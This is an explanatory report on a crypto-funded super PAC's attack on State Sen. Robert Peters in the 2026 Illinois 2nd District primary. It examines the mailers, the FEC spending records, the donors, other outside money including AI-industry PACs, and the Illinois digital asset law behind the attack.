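# The crypto super PAC attack on Robert Peters as a "corporate pawn" in the March 2026 Illinois 2nd District primary

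## The open seat, the candidates and the "corporate pawn" mailer

In the last weeks before the Illinois Democratic primary of March 17, 2026, Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies and investors, sent mail to voters in the state's 2nd Congressional District attacking State Sen. Robert Peters, a candidate for the US House, as a "corporate pawn". Peters had voted for a state law regulating cryptocurrency firms and was endorsed by Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, both longtime critics of corporate power. The news site Semafor called him an unlikely candidate for the label. He finished third. People who followed the race still disagree about why Fairshake targeted him, whether the label was fair, why a corporate-funded group chose anti-corporate language, and whether the attack changed the result.

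### The district and the open seat

The 2nd District runs from the South Side of Chicago south past Kankakee to Danville, in east-central Illinois. Peters liked to call it the most working-class district in the state, and told the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, that 40 to 50 percent of its residents were on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The paper's editors added a note correcting the figure to 36.4 percent as of early 2025.

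Robin Kelly, a Democrat, had held the seat since a special election in April 2013. When US Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois decided to retire, Kelly ran for his seat instead of for re-election. Peters quickly entered the race to succeed her, announcing his campaign on May 13, 2025, according to *Sen. Robert Peters launches bid to succeed Robin Kelly* (Isabel Miller, 2025) in Capitol Fax, a newsletter on Illinois politics.

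The Democratic primary effectively decides who represents this district in Congress. Kelly won her last general election 68 percent to 32, and the main forecasters rated the seat Solid Democratic, according to *Robert Peters (Illinois)* on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Donald Trump took 29 percent of the district's vote in 2020 and 33 percent in 2024, according to *Born Fighting*, a profile on Blue America, a site that supports progressive candidates. On the morning of the primary, Bloomberg Government's *Super PACs Swarm Illinois Democratic Primary* (2026) called the Democratic winners in the open Chicago-area seats "shoo-ins in November".

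Illinois holds no runoffs in congressional primaries, so the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. The Democratic ballot in the 2nd District had ten names. Washington Monthly's *Crypto and AIPAC Are Corrupting Democratic Primaries* (2026) argued that such crowded primaries favor outside spenders, who can help their preferred candidate win with far less than half the vote.

### The candidates

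Peters grew up in Hyde Park, the neighborhood around the University of Chicago. He was hard of hearing and had a speech impediment. His adoptive father was a civil rights lawyer and his adoptive mother a social worker. He left college during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, could not find a job and slept on his father's couch. Some years later, after working in sales at a technology company, he worked for a series of Chicago organizing groups and started a coalition against cash bail, the practice of keeping defendants in jail unless they can pay for their release. In 2019 he took over the state senate seat that Barack Obama once held, and by the time of the primary he was a majority whip, one of the chamber's party leaders. He told the Maroon he was proudest of the end of cash bail in Illinois, followed by a law that curbs health insurers' power to overrule doctors.

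Peters is on the left of the party. He campaigned for Sanders twice, joined the Democratic Socialists of America and called Israel's war in Gaza a genocide. Sanders endorsed him the day after he entered the race. In his statement, carried in The Chicagoland Journal's *Bernie Sanders endorses Robert Peters for Congress* (2025), Sanders looked forward to taking on "big money in politics". The Congressional Progressive Caucus PAC, the campaign fund of the most liberal bloc in the House, also backed Peters. The Working Families Party, a progressive party that often supports Democrats, endorsed him too, and praised him in *WFP Endorses Robert Peters for Congress in IL-02* (2026) for having "stood up to corporate interests".

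On February 10, 2026, End Citizens United (2026), an anti-corruption group named after the Supreme Court ruling that opened the way to unlimited outside spending, endorsed Peters. He had joined its campaign for candidates who reject money from corporate PACs, the committees through which companies give to politicians, and who promise to work against "dark money", political spending whose original donors the public cannot see. Within two weeks, Fairshake was sending voters in the district a mailer that called him a "corporate pawn".

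Donna Miller, who won the primary, had served since 2018 on the commission of Cook County, which includes Chicago and many of its suburbs. Before that she was an independent consultant in sales training and marketing. She campaigned on lower costs for working families and better access to health care, particularly for women. By February 25 she had raised $1.97 million, the most of any candidate, compared with $1.13 million for Peters. Peters complained about the millions that a separate group, Affordable Chicago Now!, which has links to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, was spending to get her elected.

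Jesse Jackson Jr., the son of the civil rights leader, was running for the seat he had held from 1995 until 2012. His resignation led to the special election that Kelly won. In 2013 he pleaded guilty to federal charges over spending $750,000 in campaign funds on himself, and he served 23 months in prison, according to Ballotpedia. He campaigned on his earlier record in Congress, telling voters that he had brought the district nearly a billion dollars in grants and appropriations. He had raised only $288,000 himself, although a super PAC from the artificial intelligence industry was spending on his behalf. Washington Monthly still described him on the day of the vote as Peters's "chief rival", and he finished ahead of Peters, though well behind Miller.

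### Super PACs and independent expenditures

Fairshake is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law, calls such a group an "independent expenditure-only political committee" in its *First General Counsel's Report* on a complaint against another super PAC.

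An independent expenditure is money that a group spends to support or oppose a named candidate without coordinating with any campaign. The group reports the spending to the FEC, and on each report an officer must certify, under penalty of perjury, that the group did not spend the money in "cooperation, consultation, or concert with, or at the request or suggestion of" a candidate. Miller and Jackson both stood to gain from an attack on Peters, but neither could legally have asked for the mailer, arranged to see it in advance or helped write it. No reporter who covered the mailer accused either of doing so.

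The rules also give super PACs an advantage over candidates. Federal law caps what each donor may give to a campaign, so a candidate has to raise money in small amounts. Peters said his average contribution was under $21. A super PAC can pay for a whole round of mail or television with one large check.

### The wording of the attack

Fairshake's mail called Peters a "corporate pawn" who was "bankrolled by special interests", according to The Intercept's *Crypto Spends Big in Illinois House Races to Say Consumer Rights Supporters Are Corrupt*. As evidence, Fairshake said he had accepted "nearly $140,000" in "corporate money" and cited a contribution from a "hedge fund executive", according to Semafor, which also quoted the mail.

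The figures can be checked, and Semafor reported in the same article that Peters had accepted the specific donations Fairshake cited. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether donations of that size and kind justify labels like "corporate pawn," which is a matter of opinion.

None of the quoted phrases mentions cryptocurrency. Axios' *Crypto industry quietly powers negative campaign ads in Illinois* (2026) reports that Fairshake avoided the subject in its attacks across the state. A commercial against Lt. Gov. Juliana Stratton, who was running for the Senate, tied her to a convicted former speaker of the Illinois House, and one against La Shawn Ford, a state representative running in the neighboring 7th District, brought up an old tax case.

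Mail was the cheaper part of the campaign against Peters. In its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), Fairshake listed $41,027.28 to Kinetic Campaigns, a firm with a Virginia address, for the production, printing and postage of direct mail about him. The form lists Fairshake's spending on the race for the year so far as $82,054.56, exactly double that amount, which suggests an earlier mailing at the same price. The Intercept also referred to "mailers" in the plural.

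Washington Monthly reported that Fairshake spent $500,000 on a second ad, which accused Peters of "smearing progressives" and claimed that "a dark money super PAC" was "flooding money into the race for Peters". The magazine complained that the ad neither explained the first charge nor gave specifics for the second. The magazine did not say where the ad ran, but it was probably on television. The ad cost about twelve times as much as the reported mailing, and Peters, interviewed after the vote for Illinois Public Media's *Why did super PACs spend millions lying to Illinois voters?*, recalled "a mailer and then of course TV ads". The mailer had portrayed Peters as compromised by donations he had taken himself, while the second ad focused on money that others were spending to help him.

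### From the first reports to the vote

Fairshake had chosen Peters as a target by mid-February. Its entry for the mailing lists two dates, February 13 and February 23, and the form has fields for the date of payment or commitment and the date of distribution. Fairshake probably ordered the mail on the 13th and sent it out on the 23rd.

The plan became public between those dates, when Politico reported that Fairshake would spend at least $1 million each against Peters and Ford, who had both voted for the state's new cryptocurrency rules. Rich Miller (2026) reproduced the report on Capitol Fax on February 18 in *Totally uncoordinated, I'm sure*. Peters remembered first hearing that something was coming, then getting firmer information through his staff.

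Fairshake filed its report with the FEC on February 25, two days after the mailing and just under three weeks before the primary. By the next day, Peters's allies were citing the attack as a reason to support him. In Food & Water Action's *Peters is the Climate Champion in this Race* (2026), two environmental groups endorsed him and blamed the venture capitalist and Trump donor Marc Andreessen for a $1 million campaign against him.

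Peters began responding at about the same time. About three weeks before the vote, Capitol Fax published his comment that the crypto spending was "right wing billionaire driven". In the Maroon interview, a week before the primary, he said Fairshake was angry that he had worked to regulate cryptocurrency and wanted to punish people who did. In a comment published by The Intercept, he said Trump's top donors had paid for the mailer to "buy a lapdog in this congressional seat" who would let them escape regulation.

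Warren had endorsed Peters before Fairshake called him a corporate pawn in mail it dated February 23. The Politico report that Rich Miller quoted on February 18 already described Peters as having her backing, and the Maroon referred to her endorsement the week before the vote. Semafor wrote that she "joined him on Friday", meaning March 13, which could suggest that she came to his defense after the mail had gone out. Semafor may have meant a joint appearance, since Warren was in Illinois that Friday for a rally with Stratton.

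The phrase "corporate pawn" reached national readers late. The Intercept published its article on Sunday, March 15, and Semafor followed on Monday, the day before the primary. Voters had been getting the mail for about three weeks by then. Fairshake declined to comment to either outlet. Peters told Semafor that the attack was "kind of insulting — not just to me, but to the voters". Miller won, Jackson came second and Peters took about 12 percent. The day after the primary, Fortune (2026) put Fairshake's spending against him at more than $800,000.

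## Who paid for the attack and who else spent on the race

Most of Fairshake's money came from the cryptocurrency companies Coinbase and Ripple and from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fairshake spent $817,066 against Peters. Other groups spent about $6.3 million on the race, most of it to help Donna Miller.

### Fairshake's donors

Coinbase, which runs the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the United States, is the biggest donor to Fairshake and its affiliates. It has given them $64.3 million since December 2024, according to Citation Needed's *FairShake*, part of an online tracker of the industry's political money. The first gift, $23 million on December 20, 2024, was in bitcoin. Coinbase gave another $15 million in March 2025, $5 million each in April and June, and $8.1 million in October. The remaining $8.2 million came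 in May 2025 through Coinbase Commerce, its payments service.

Ripple, another cryptocurrency company, gave $48.5 million, nearly all of it in two payments on January 21 and August 29, 2025. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $12 million each on December 10, 2025, about nine weeks before Fairshake ordered its February mailing about Peters. Their firm has invested in both Coinbase and Ripple, according to The Intercept's *Who's Spending in Your Congressional Election?* (2026), so the main donors have overlapping financial interests. These donors together supplied about 93 percent of the $147.1 million the tracker records for the whole network.

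The environmental groups that endorsed Peters blamed Andreessen for the campaign. He was one of its backers, but he personally gave about a twelfth of the network's money, and Coinbase gave more than five times as much. Peters attributed the mailer to "Trump's top donors", which has some basis. Coinbase gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and later contributed to his White House ballroom project, as The Intercept reported before the primary, and Andreessen is one of Trump's best-known defenders in the technology industry. But the network also supports Democrats. According to the tracker, it has spent $30.5 million supporting Democratic candidates and $74.8 million supporting Republicans, plus $35.7 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans.

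A super PAC pools its contributions, so nobody can say whose money paid for the mailer. Fairshake's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for May shows that the committee began the year with $191.0 million in cash and had since taken in only $380 in contributions. Fairshake therefore attacked Peters with money that donors had given before 2026 for its general purposes. No published record shows that any of them chose him as a target. The attack cost less than half of one percent of Fairshake's cash at the start of the year. From January through May, Fairshake earned $2.7 million in bank interest, more than three times what it spent on Peters.

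### Fairshake and its affiliates

Fairshake passes money to two other super PACs, Defend American Jobs for Republican races and Protect Progress for Democratic ones. In the first five months of 2026, it transferred $50 million to its affiliates. Protect Progress depends almost entirely on Fairshake. According to the Citation Needed tracker, it raised $350,000 from its own donors and spent $30.2 million.

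Splitting the network by party lets donors give to only one side. Ron Conway, an investor and major Democratic donor, gave to Protect Progress in 2024, then broke with the network over its support for a Republican Senate candidate in Ohio. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter campaign finance rules, told The Intercept that the arrangement misleads voters, who are more likely to trust a message from a group that appears to support their own party.

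In the 2nd District, though, Fairshake paid for the attack on Peters under its own name rather than through its Democratic affiliate. The political data service Legis1 lists only three candidates on whom Fairshake spent directly in this election cycle. All three are Illinois Democrats whom it opposed: it spent $10,000,409 against Juliana Stratton, $2,479,136 against La Shawn Ford and $817,066 against Peters. Those amounts add up, to the dollar, to the independent expenditure total in Fairshake's May report. The spending against Peters was about 6 percent of that total.

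### How the total reached $817,066

Outside groups have to report large independent expenditures to the FEC within 48 hours, or within 24 hours in the last weeks before an election. In these reports, such as the one Fairshake filed on February 25, each entry lists the firm that received the money, the amount, the purpose, the dates, the candidate, and whether the spending supports or opposes that candidate. The last figure is a running total of the group's spending that year on the same election for the same office.

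The running total for Peters, $82,054.56, covered two mailings that cost the same amount. Fairshake had reported the first on February 17. The same page lists a mailing against Ford, with a running total of $1,619,692.30. Three weeks before the vote, Fairshake had spent nearly twenty times as much on Ford as on Peters.

The next day, Fairshake reported spending $639,107 on a media buy against Peters and $13,850 on producing the ad. It reported two more mailings on March 4 and March 11, each again costing $41,027.28. The four mailings cost $164,109 altogether, about a fifth of the total, and the ad accounted for the rest.

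Washington Monthly's figure of $500,000 for the second ad was therefore too low. The phrase "corporate pawn", for which the campaign became known, accounted for a fairly small part of the spending. Even if all four mailings used it, Fairshake spent about four times as much on the ad that accused Peters of "smearing progressives".

Fairshake seems to have stopped spending against Peters about a week before the primary. Follow the Crypto, a database of the industry's election spending, has no entries about him dated March 10 or later, though Fairshake was still paying for text messages against Ford on March 14. The final mailing, reported on March 11, was probably ordered a little earlier.

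Fairshake spent about 18 percent less on Peters than the $1 million minimum that Politico had said to expect. Politico gave the same minimum for Ford, but Fairshake spent nearly two and a half times that minimum on him. It has not explained the difference. The campaign against Peters may have cost a little more than the reported figure, because polling and consultants' fees count as operating costs and do not have to be assigned to a race. The $3.3 million figure that appeared in coverage before the vote covered both Peters and Ford, and three quarters of it was spent on Ford.

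### Outside spending in the whole race

Outside groups had reported spending $7.1 million in the district by March 11, according to Chicago political consultant Frank Calabrese. Heartland Signal's *Donna Miller projected to win Illinois 2nd District seat* reproduced his figures. The table gives the amounts in full, including a few smaller items omitted from his published summary.

| Group | Interest behind it | Aim | Reported spending |
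|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Chicago Now! | Pro-Israel donors, including AIPAC's super PAC | For Miller | $4,379,243 |
| Think Big | AI industry | For Jackson | $1,395,163 |
| Fairshake | Cryptocurrency industry | Against Peters | $817,066 |
| Progressive Promise | Progressive politics | For Peters | $210,000 |
| Working Families Party PAC | Progressive party | For Peters | $112,500 |
| National Nurses United | Nurses' union | For Peters | $100,000 |
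| American Dental Association | Dentists | For Miller | $71,870 |
| People's Action Power | Progressive organizing | For Peters | $30,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$7,115,842** |

The FEC filings support these numbers. Affordable Chicago Now! reported a running total of $3,280,921.34 on March 6, and about $1.1 million in later entries brings that to the figure in the table. The $210,000 from Progressive Promise also matches its filing, which lists $200,000 of it as a television buy. Other counts differ slightly; the advertising tracker AdImpact put the spending for Miller at nearly $4.5 million, according to Axios' *AIPAC finally notches some Democratic primary wins* (2026).

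For two of the candidates, outside groups spent more than the campaigns had raised. Affordable Chicago Now! spent more than twice the $1.97 million that Miller had raised by February 25, and Think Big spent nearly five times Jackson's $288,000. The four groups that supported Peters spent a total of $452,500, about 40% of the $1.13 million he had raised and a little over half of what Fairshake spent attacking him.

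Fairshake's ad claimed that "a dark money super PAC" was "flooding money into the race for Peters". This probably referred to Progressive Promise, the largest spender on his side, which spent about a quarter as much as Fairshake spent on its own campaign.

### Affordable Chicago Now! and AIPAC

Affordable Chicago Now! was the biggest spender in the race and the hardest for voters to identify. It was a pop-up super PAC, a group that forms shortly before an election and discloses its donors only after the vote. It formed in January 2026. The American Prospect (2026), a left-leaning magazine, reported on February 6 that the group's first television ads were generic, positive accounts of Miller's life that did not mention Israel. In all, the group paid for eight rounds of mail and two of phone calls, but it spent most of its money on airtime.

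AIPAC, a nonprofit, works in elections through separate committees. One is an ordinary PAC, which can give directly to candidates within legal limits. Another is United Democracy Project, a super PAC that AIPAC acknowledges as its own. Affordable Chicago Now! did not acknowledge any connection to AIPAC during the campaign.

Reporters found signs of a link to AIPAC. The Washington Post found that a firm working for Affordable Chicago Now! shared an address with the firm that ran phone banks for United Democracy Project, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. The Chicago Tribune compared the names and postal codes of Miller's donors with AIPAC's records. About two thirds of the roughly $2 million she had raised came from people who had given to AIPAC or United Democracy Project since 2023, according to a Tribune passage quoted in Capitol Fax. That money went to Miller's campaign,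 was subject to contribution limits, and is separate from the $4.4 million that Affordable Chicago Now! spent.

Affordable Chicago Now! could keep its donors private until after the vote because the FEC requires super PACs to report large ad buys sooner than donations. A super PAC has a day or two to report a large ad buy, but it names its donors only in periodic reports. A committee that files monthly has until the 20th to report the previous month's donations, so anyone who gave to one on or after February 1 could stay unnamed until March 20, three days after the primary. Affordable Chicago Now! reported its first spending on February 6, and voters could look up its purchases throughout the campaign but not its donors.

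Fairshake's donors were easy to find by comparison. On January 30, more than six weeks before the vote, Axios' *Leading crypto PAC has already raised $193M for 2026* (2026) listed the amounts of recent gifts from Coinbase, Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz. Peters and Ford both complained about outside spending in their races as "dark money," but the term in its usual sense does not fit Fairshake. A voter who received the mailer would still have had to know what Fairshake was, or look it up.

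The reports filed on March 20 confirmed the link between Affordable Chicago Now! and AIPAC. AIPAC's super PAC, United Democracy Project, had given more than $5.3 million to Affordable Chicago Now! and Elect Chicago Women, a sister group active in other districts, according to the local newsletter The Chicago 312. Al Jazeera's *How AIPAC channels millions through shell PACs ahead of US midterms* put Affordable Chicago Now!'s share at about $1.3 million. The groups' other donors included Michael Sacks, the head of a Chicago asset management firm, and Tony Davis, a co-founder of a private equity firm.

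It is fair to call the spending for Miller AIPAC-linked, but the figures do not show that AIPAC's super PAC paid for all of it. The $1.3 million would cover about 30 percent of what Affordable Chicago Now! spent. The real share could be higher, because the March 20 reports covered gifts only through the end of February, and the group reported about $2 million of its spending in March. Brendan Glavin of OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, seems about right in describing the Chicago groups to Michigan Public (2026) as "substantially funded from UDP or through other related sources".

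Glavin added that AIPAC is not the only organization to set up local affiliates under neutral names. It has used the technique heavily, though. In *The Pro-Israel Super PAC Cinematic Universe*, Dayen (2026) counted nine PACs that by June had received money from United Democracy Project and another pro-Israel group, Democratic Majority for Israel.

### The AI industry's money

Jackson had the support of Think Big, which handles Democratic races for Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants a single national AI framework instead of separate state laws. In January 2026 Jackson published an opinion article about the benefits of AI. By mid-February Think Big had spent more than $1.1 million on digital advertising for him, and it later added about $278,000. Jackson's spokesman, John Digles, told The American Prospect that underserved communities "must not miss another economic shift",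 and that AI had to be developed and regulated to meet their needs.

Leading the Future and Fairshake have some of the same people behind them. Andreessen and Horowitz fund both. Other donors to Leading the Future include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna. Josh Vlasto, a former press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer, spoke for Fairshake in January 2026 and for Leading the Future the next month, as one of its two chief strategists. The American Prospect reported that he was modeling the AI network on Fairshake's success in 2024.

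Andreessen and Horowitz helped finance both the attack on Peters and the advertising for one of his main rivals. No reporter has produced evidence that the two networks planned this together, and each had its own reasons to get involved. Attacking Peters would also have been an odd way to elect Jackson, because Miller had far more money behind her and could gain just as easily from his losses. A joint plan could well have been legal, since the statement that super PACs sign on their FEC reports rules out cooperation with candidates and parties, not with other super PACs.

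Reports conflict on whether a second AI group was involved. The day after the primary, Matt Brown (2026) of the Associated Press reported in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* that Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent about $1 million against Jackson. The PAC belongs to a rival network that favors some AI safety rules. Some of the PAC's money comes from the AI company Anthropic, which donated to Public First Action, a nonprofit that then donated to the PAC. Public First Action does not disclose its other donors, and its spokesman told The Intercept that Anthropic has no role in directing the spending.

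The records suggest that Brown was wrong and that two parts of the AI industry did not fight each other in the district. Transformer's *IL House District 02 Primary*, a page in a tracker that links its totals to FEC filings, lists $1.43 million from Think Big in support of Jackson and nothing from any AI group against him. Calabrese's tally, which ran to within a week of the vote, does not include Jobs and Democracy PAC. IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*, a post-election review of the main outside spenders, also omits it and names only Think Big as a source of AI money in this race.

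Late spending cannot explain the gap, because Jobs and Democracy PAC would have had to report it within 24 hours, and Transformer's page covers the completed race. The PAC filed such reports for other races, including one in April for a House race in Ohio, but no known filing shows it spending against Jackson. The Associated Press figure is almost certainly a mistake. Without it, Fairshake is the only outside group known to have paid for attacks on any candidate in the 2nd District. Every other group in the table reported its spending as support.

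### How much was spent "against" Peters

Some accounts make the campaign against Peters sound much larger than $817,066. Heartland Signal wrote that corporate PACs had "funneled over $6 million against Peters". That total includes the $4.4 million spent for Miller and the $1.4 million spent for Jackson, as well as Fairshake's spending.

Speaking alongside Sanders in the week before the vote, Peters said that AIPAC, AI and crypto groups were spending millions to keep him out of Congress because he had spoken out against them. There is some truth to this, since advertising that helped Miller or Jackson made it harder for Peters to win the nomination.

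The same reasoning applies to the other candidates. Jackson could say that he had faced the $4.4 million spent on Miller, and Miller could count Think Big's money as spending against her. The pro-Israel donors had reasons to prefer Miller to both Jackson and Peters. In a survey by the Chicago public radio station WBEZ, Jackson supported conditions on US aid to Israel, said Israel had committed genocide in Gaza and denounced AIPAC's support. Peters went further and opposed all such aid, while Miller gave no clear answers. The American Prospect described the AI money for Jackson as going "up directly against AIPAC", so the spending does not look like a single campaign aimed at Peters.

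Peters faced $817,066 in attack spending, while his two main rivals together had about $5.8 million in outside help.

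## Why the crypto industry opposed Peters

In 2025 Peters co-sponsored and voted for an Illinois law that requires cryptocurrency companies to register with the state and follow its consumer protection rules. The industry wanted a single set of federal rules instead. Fairshake didn't mention this dispute in its ads and declined to explain why it chose its targets, so its motives have to be inferred from the law, the positions of Peters's rivals and its choice of other targets.

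### What the law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Digital Assets and Consumer Protection Act*, which began as Senate Bill 1797, covers businesses that exchange, transfer or store digital assets for Illinois residents, even if the business is in another state. It defines a digital asset broadly as something digital, other than government-issued money, that people use to make payments, measure prices or store wealth. The definition includes stablecoins, whose issuers promise a fixed value, and memecoins, but not reward points, video game currency or event tickets.

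The law exempts insured banks, shops that accept cryptocurrency as payment, and people who write software or run the computers that validate transactions. Individuals can still trade directly with each other. The rules therefore apply mainly to companies like Coinbase, which trade and hold assets for customers.

These companies must register with the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR). An application costs at least $5,000 and must include five years of business history, any criminal convictions and the fingerprints of senior executives. Registered companies must renew every year, keep enough capital to operate safely, and have written programs against fraud, money laundering and cyberattacks. They also pay $150 an hour for each examiner and share the department's remaining supervision costs according to how much they trade and hold for Illinois residents,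 so the largest exchanges pay the most.

Before doing business with a customer, a company must disclose:

- its fees, and whether any insurance covers the customer's assets
- whether the customer can reverse a transfer, and who is liable for an unauthorized one
- every service outage in the past 12 months, with its cause
- in bold type, that Illinois has not approved or endorsed any digital asset

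Companies must also give 14 days' notice of fee changes and run a toll-free line where customers can reach a person. A company that holds customers' assets must keep them separate from its own and may not lend them out. If it goes bankrupt, its creditors cannot claim those assets.

IDFPR, which enforces the law, can inspect a company without notice, revoke its registration and seek restitution for customers. Fines for operating without registration can reach $100,000 a day, according to Mondaq's *Illinois enacts digital asset consumer protection and kiosk laws*. Residents can also sue over violations of the customer protection rules, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *DIGITAL ASSETS & CONS PROT ACT*.

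Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on August 18, 2025, and it took effect that day, but most of its requirements for companies start later. PolicyRisk gives January 1, 2027, as the start date for the main customer protection rules, and companies have until July 1, 2027, to register. No company had to register yet when Fairshake attacked Peters. IDFPR was still taking comments on its proposed rules until June 29, 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Illinois Digital Assets and Consumer Protection Act*.

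The law applies only "to the extent not preempted by federal law". Congress could therefore override much of it, and Peters was running for a seat in Congress.

### Peters's vote and co-sponsorship

State Sen. Mark Walker introduced the bill in February 2025. Peters became a co-sponsor on April 9, the day before the Senate passed it 39 to 17, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official bill history, *SB1797* (2025). He was one of 14 co-sponsors, and Walker filed all the Senate amendments. The House passed an amended version on May 30, and the Senate accepted the changes 41 to 15 on June 1.

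The bill history gives only totals for the Senate votes, but Politico, in the report that Rich Miller reproduced, and The Intercept both state that Peters, a co-sponsor, voted yes. The Illinois House of Representatives' *House Journal* (2025) lists La Shawn Ford, Fairshake's target in the 7th District, among the 76 members who voted for the bill. Thirty-eight voted against it and one voted present.

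Peters's support for the law was typical of Democrats in the Illinois legislature, who held 78 House seats and 40 Senate seats. The votes split almost entirely along party lines. An earlier version had passed the House with bipartisan support in 2023, according to IDFPR's *Digital Assets and Consumer Protection Act (“DACPA”)*, a fact sheet on the bill.

### The industry's case against state rules

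The Crypto Council for Innovation (2025), an industry group, objected to the bill in a letter to Pritzker on July 10, five weeks before he signed it. The group argued that a "50-state patchwork" of rules would hold back innovation and push companies overseas. A cryptocurrency exchange can serve the whole country through one app, but under state regulation it may need dozens of licenses, each with its own fees, reports and inspections.

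The council also objected to the Illinois bill in particular, saying it went well beyond the rules in New York and California, with higher fees, more supervision of affiliated companies and impractical requirements for separating customers' funds. It called the cost of getting and keeping a license "prohibitive" for many companies, and noted that California exempts some smaller ones. Companies that already had other Illinois financial licenses would have to go through a second process.

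It also doubted that the state could run the system well. IDFPR planned to hire only 10 people over three years, while New York had 60 working on virtual currency and California planned to hire 40. A company could meet every legal requirement and still wait a long time for approval.

House Republicans went further and said the bill would end the industry, according to Capitol Fax's *Crypto regulatory bill advancing in both chambers* (2025). The council responded more mildly, thanking the sponsors for narrowing the bill and asking for follow-up legislation and more time. It did not ask Pritzker to veto the bill.

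Some Democrats also wanted federal rules. Nikki Budzinski, who represents another Illinois district in Congress, supported the CLARITY Act, a bill to regulate cryptocurrency markets nationally. In her office's *Congresswoman Budzinski Statement on Vote to Regulate Digital Assets and Protect Consumers*, she argued that delay would leave people unprotected against another failure like that of FTX, an exchange that collapsed in 2022.

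The patchwork argument is strong for small companies, which have fewer customers to spread the cost of each license across. It is weaker for Coinbase and Ripple, Fairshake's largest donors, which can more easily afford compliance staff. Illinois also partly addressed the problem by letting companies with a New York license get a conditional registration and letting exchanges skip certification for coins that New York had already approved.

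The Intercept reported that crypto companies wanted federal rules that were both uniform and looser. Congress could adopt rules as strict as those in Illinois for the whole country, but the companies had reason to expect looser ones. Axios noted that since the 2024 elections, Congress had passed a major stablecoin bill and the Senate had confirmed industry-friendly regulators.

### The case for the law

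Supporters of the bill argued that people who keep money with a cryptocurrency company deserve the kind of protection they get at a bank. They compared it with rules that already applied to more than 3,200 banks, credit unions and other financial firms in Illinois. New York, Louisiana and California had similar systems, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Illinois Adopts Regulatory Regime for Digital Assets* (2025).

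Pritzker presented the law as a response to federal deregulation. He said the Trump administration was "letting crypto bros write federal policy", according to IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Historic Legislation to Protect Consumers from Cryptocurrency Scams* (2025). In his view, waiting for Congress would leave customers unprotected or subject to rules the industry had shaped.

The same announcement cited FBI figures showing that Illinois consumers lost $272 million to fraud involving cryptocurrency in 2024. Walker had earlier cited losses of more than $163 million in 2023, in the Illinois Senate Democratic Caucus' *Walker Crypto Committee*. The problem is serious, but these figures don't measure how much of it the law would prevent. A scammer can persuade someone to send cryptocurrency to a stranger through a properly registered exchange. A separate law that Pritzker signed the same day deals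 more directly with scams at cryptocurrency kiosks. It limits new customers' transactions and requires refunds for those who are scammed. The Crypto Council for Innovation supported licensing kiosk operators.

Walker also argued that regulation would help the industry. In the Illinois Senate Democratic Caucus' *Walker advances bill to strengthen consumer protections from digital asset fraud*, he said cryptocurrency had to overcome its "lack of public credibility" to grow.

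### The grades for Peters's rivals

Donna Miller and Jesse Jackson Jr. both had an A from Stand With Crypto, an industry advocacy group that grades politicians on cryptocurrency policy. The Intercept reported that the grades reflected the candidates' promises to pass legislation the industry wanted. Neither campaign responded to The Intercept's questions.

Fairshake could therefore gain from Peters's defeat whether Miller or Jackson won, which may be why it paid only for attacks on Peters. In the 7th District, City Treasurer Melissa Conyears-Ervin, one of Ford's main opponents, also had an A.

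Fairshake had to choose its targets before the election, and on the available evidence either Miller or Jackson looked better for the industry than Peters, although an A based on campaign promises does not guarantee how someone will vote in Congress.

### Why Fairshake chose Peters

Fairshake may have wanted to punish Peters for his vote. The Intercept described the Illinois attacks as "payback", and Peters saw them the same way.

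Nearly every Democrat in the legislature supported the law, so the vote alone cannot explain the choice. Two of them, State Sen. Mike Simmons and State Rep. Hoan Huynh, were also running for Congress, in the 9th District. Simmons was a co-sponsor like Peters, yet Fairshake reported no spending of its own against either man. The amounts Fairshake spent also do not match the candidates' roles in passing the law. It spent three times as much against Ford, who was not a sponsor, as against Peters. About three quarters of its direct spending went against Juliana Stratton, the lieutenant governor, who had no vote on the bill but belonged to the administration that supported it.

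Another possibility is that Fairshake wanted to warn other state legislators. That would fit the timing, since Illinois had not finished writing its rules, the industry was asking for changes to the law, and other states were working on similar rules. A legislator who hoped to run for Congress might hesitate to support such rules after seeing what happened to Peters and Ford.

Voters could not have learned from the ads why Fairshake objected to Peters, but legislators could have learned it from Politico, which connected the attacks to the law before Fairshake's ad against Peters appeared. Still, any well-publicized attack on a supporter of the law might frighten other legislators, whatever the reason for it. No public statement from Fairshake shows that it aimed to frighten them, and Ford's victory made the attacks less convincing as a warning.

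The best explanation is that Fairshake wanted to keep a likely critic out of Congress. Axios reported that the super PAC was spending in Illinois to weaken candidates it believed could oppose crypto-friendly legislation. This explains why Fairshake attacked Stratton, Peters and Ford, and why it was willing to let either Miller or Jackson benefit. It may also explain why Fairshake left Simmons and Huynh alone, since neither was a front-runner in the 9th District.

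The industry had good reason to expect Peters to oppose it. He had co-sponsored the state law and had the support of Elizabeth Warren, one of the industry's leading critics in the Senate. The seat was also safe, so the primary winner could be voting on cryptocurrency laws for a long time.

Under this explanation, Peters's vote for the Illinois law still matters as evidence of what he would do in Congress. Fairshake may also have been angry about the vote, but a desire to punish would not easily explain, as the main purpose, why it spent most of its money on someone who had not voted on the bill.

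### Peters's wider explanation

Peters believed he had become a target because of the cryptocurrency law, his work on an AI task force, and his criticism of Israel. The last two explain the opposition he faced from outside groups in general better than they explain Fairshake's attack.

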